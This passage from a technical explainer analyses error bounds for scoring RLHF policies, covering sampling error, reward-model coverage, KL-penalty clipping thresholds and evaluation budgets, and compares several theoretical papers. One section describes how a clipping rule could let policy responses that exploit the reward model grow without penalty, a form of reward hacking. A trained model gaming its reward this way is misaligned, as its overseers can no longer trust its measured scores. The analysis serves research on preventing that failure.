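Tang and colleagues consider a test on n prompts with K sampled responses to each. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The measured score is the average of the learned reward minus β · ℓ_τ, and the target is the average true reward minus β times the exact KL. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between them is at most

(1 + 2βτ) · α + C · ε + β · E[max(|ℓ| − τ, 0)]

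where α = √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)

The proof replaces the finite test with unlimited samples, then the clipped penalty with the exact KL, and finally the learned reward with the true one. The total gap is at most the sum of the gaps from these three steps.

The first term is the sampling error. Each response contributes a number between −βτ and 1 + βτ, a range of 1 + 2βτ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values with a known range can differ from its expected value. Tang and colleagues apply it once to the choice of prompts and once to the responses, which gives the two parts of α. With δ = 0.05, n = 1,000 and K = 4, α is 0.070. Unlimited responses to the same 1,000 prompts would lower it only to 0.047, because the error from sampling prompts would remain.

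The second term is the reward-shift error. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it was trained on, and C is the coverage coefficient, √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from that data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues' χ² penalty uses the same inequality, which is extended here to cover prompts. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. For example, if 40% of users' prompts concern programming but only 10% of those in the preference data do, the factor for prompts is √(0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9), or 1.41.

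The third term is β times the clipping error, which is the average amount by which clipping shrinks the log-ratios. More samples do not reduce this term, because the clipped penalty is a different objective from the exact one.

Tang and colleagues bound the size of this error, but we can also work out its usual direction. A response with a log-ratio below −τ is less than e^(−τ) times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so all such responses together make up less than e^(−τ) of the policy's output, or 0.7% at τ = 5. Clipping therefore mostly reduces large positive log-ratios, and the clipped estimate is usually lower than the true KL.

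### Choosing the threshold

A lower τ reduces the sampling error but raises the clipping error. Suppose τ rises by a small amount h. The sampling error grows by 2αβh, and the clipping error falls by βh times the share of responses with |ℓ| above τ. The two changes balance when

share of responses with |ℓ| > τ = 2α

β cancels, so the rule is to clip the top 2α share of log-ratios by size. With δ = 0.05 and K = 4, the shares are:

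| Prompts | Share to clip |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% |

With 19 prompts or fewer, 2α exceeds 1 and the rule sets τ to zero. This removes the penalty from the score altogether.

To see what the rule gains, suppose the log-ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of 4.5, as for Schulman's bell curves at that KL. With β = 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, the parts of the bound that depend on τ are:

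| τ | Sampling error due to the penalty | Clipping error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.159 |
| 14.8 (the rule) | 0.104 | 0.016 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.211 |

The rule minimizes the sum, but the bound greatly overstates the noise because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, not their typical spread. Without clipping, the 95% margin of error on the penalty would be between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on how similar the four responses to a prompt are. The rule would add a bias of 0.016 to remove a smaller amount of noise. Clipping is more worthwhile when the log-ratios have a heavier tail, because a few extreme samples can distort an ordinary average.

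The theorem also requires τ to be fixed in advance. Choosing τ from the same responses used for the test is a heuristic, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing it from a separate sample would avoid the problem.

During training, the clipping rule could also weaken the KL penalty on an exploit. Suppose 5% of the policy's responses exploit the reward model and have the largest log-ratios. A rule that clips the top 14% clips all of them, so their log-ratios can grow further without increasing the penalty. These responses can also become more common without raising the threshold much, until they make up about 14% of the output.

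### More prompts or more responses

The same sampling error gives a rule for dividing a test budget. If every response costs the same and prompts are free, one response per prompt is best, because each new prompt adds information about both prompts and responses. In practice, the model must process a prompt once before it can answer. This step is called prefill, and later responses to the same prompt can reuse its result. Each response then has its own cost for writing the tokens, called decoding. Minimising the sampling error for a fixed total cost gives

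K = (prefill cost / decode cost)^(2/3), with a minimum of 1

If prefill takes eight times as much compute as generating one response, the rule gives K = 4 responses per prompt. A compute budget equal to generating 12,000 responses then covers 1,000 prompts with four responses each, or 1,333 prompts with one each. The bound on the sampling error is 13% lower with four responses per prompt than with one. For a short question with a long answer, decoding takes more compute than prefill, and the rule gives one response per prompt.

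This rule is for measuring a policy, not for training it. GRPO and RLOO train by comparing responses to the same prompt, which is impossible with K = 1.

Tang and colleagues also derive a version that uses variances instead of ranges:

K ≈ √((prefill cost / decode cost) · (variance within prompts / variance between prompts))

again with a minimum of 1. If the two costs are equal but scores vary nine times as much within a prompt as between prompts, K is 3. They do not derive a similar rule for the number of preference labels.

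### How much the bound allows at realistic KLs

The reward-shift term soon outgrows the others. If the prompts match and the reference policy wrote the reward model's training data, C² is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. As in Huang, Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, this is never less than e^KL, so C is at least e^(KL/2). Since all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the term gives no information once C · ε reaches 1:

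| KL (nats) | C is at least | Largest useful ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 148 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 8,100 | 0.0001 |

These are the best cases, in which every response has the same log-ratio. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, C is e^KL, or about 22,000 at 10 nats. A policy can still be good when the bound is useless, as with Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers.

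In the example with 1,000 prompts and τ = 14.8, the sampling and clipping errors add up to 0.19. With an ε of 0.05, the reward-shift term is at least 7.4. Tuning τ would make no practical difference to the total.

A developer cannot measure ε directly either, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If a reward model adds 0.2 to every score for one prompt, ε rises even though the optimal policy stays the same, so the bound includes some harmless errors.

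Fresh comparisons can reduce C dramatically. Suppose the current policy wrote 10% of the responses in the reward model's training data, and the prompts match. No response can then be more than ten times as common in the policy's output as in that data, so C is at most √10, or 3.2, at any KL. ε now includes errors on the new responses, which may be harder to keep small, and C grows again as the policy moves on. Still, this is a strong theoretical reason for the retraining that Ziegler, Bai and their colleagues had used. (Tang and colleagues write π_ref for both the KL reference and the source of the training responses, but this part of their proof does not need the two to be the same.)

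### A bound on testing, not on training

The inequality applies to one policy chosen before the test. A developer who tests several saved versions and keeps the best may pick one that scored well by chance. Tang and colleagues account for this with PAC-Bayes theory, which adds a term to the sampling error that measures how strongly the choice depends on the test data. For a choice among M versions saved before the test, the term is log M. With 20 versions, 1,000 prompts and four responses per prompt, α rises from 0.070 to 0.095.

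They also treat the last phase of training as random movement around a stable optimum. This makes the extra term a sum over all the model's parameters. If each of 7 billion parameters contributed only 0.001 nats, α would stay above 1 until the test had nearly 8 million prompts.

Neither version describes how training reaches a policy. The bound adds the reward-shift and clipping errors, but one can increase the other during training. In the nonsense example, clipping at τ = 5 raises the KL of the optimal policy from 0.2 to nearly 14 nats and C from 22 to about 1,000. The threshold rule does not account for this because it holds the policy fixed while τ changes. The paper and its appendix contain no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rule helps or harms a real run.

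The evidence that clipping fixes instability is also indirect. Tang and colleagues cite *A Comedy of Estimators* to support the claim that extreme log-ratios are dangerous. However, that paper's runs with k1 in the loss had a more basic fault, because the penalty's gradient averages to zero even when no log-ratio is extreme.

### Two analyses with an exact KL

A few weeks earlier, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) had released a different analysis, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the trainer knows the true rewards, that these rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the KL is computed exactly. The remaining error comes from training on only n prompts.

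The analysis uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes if one training prompt is replaced by another. If the training prompts cover nearly all the relevant features, the performance gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The rate does not depend on the number of features, but the constant in front can be large if the training prompts cover some features only weakly.

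Unlike Tang and colleagues, they also analyse the optimiser. After T steps, the bound on the shortfall is of order

T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) for gradients computed on all prompts

T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) for gradients computed on one random prompt at a time

T must be about n² or n⁴ for the first term to be as small as the second. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million or a trillion steps. Simulations with 24 and 32 features followed the predicted trends, but Li and colleagues did not test a language model.

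More training always helps in Li and colleagues' bound, but it eventually lowered the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because the bound is for a policy trained on the true reward, which leaves no reward-model errors to exploit. Li and colleagues warn that developers could underestimate alignment errors if they use the paper's guarantees where the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

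Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, do include learning the reward. They also use an exact KL, and they assume that the true reward is among the functions the reward model can represent. Their two-stage method collects feedback on the reference policy's responses, then on those of a policy learned from that feedback. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs for a given shortfall on the penalised objective is

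max(D²/β², 1/(β · shortfall))

D, another measure of coverage, limits how much two candidate reward functions can differ on any response, relative to their typical difference on the reference policy's responses. With β = 0.05 and D = 10, the first quantity is 40,000. For a shortfall of 0.01, the second is 2,000, so coverage determines the number of samples needed. But the first quantity does not grow as the target shortfall shrinks, and the second exceeds it only when the shortfall is below 0.0005. In earlier analyses, coverage typically multiplied the number of samples needed at every level of precision.
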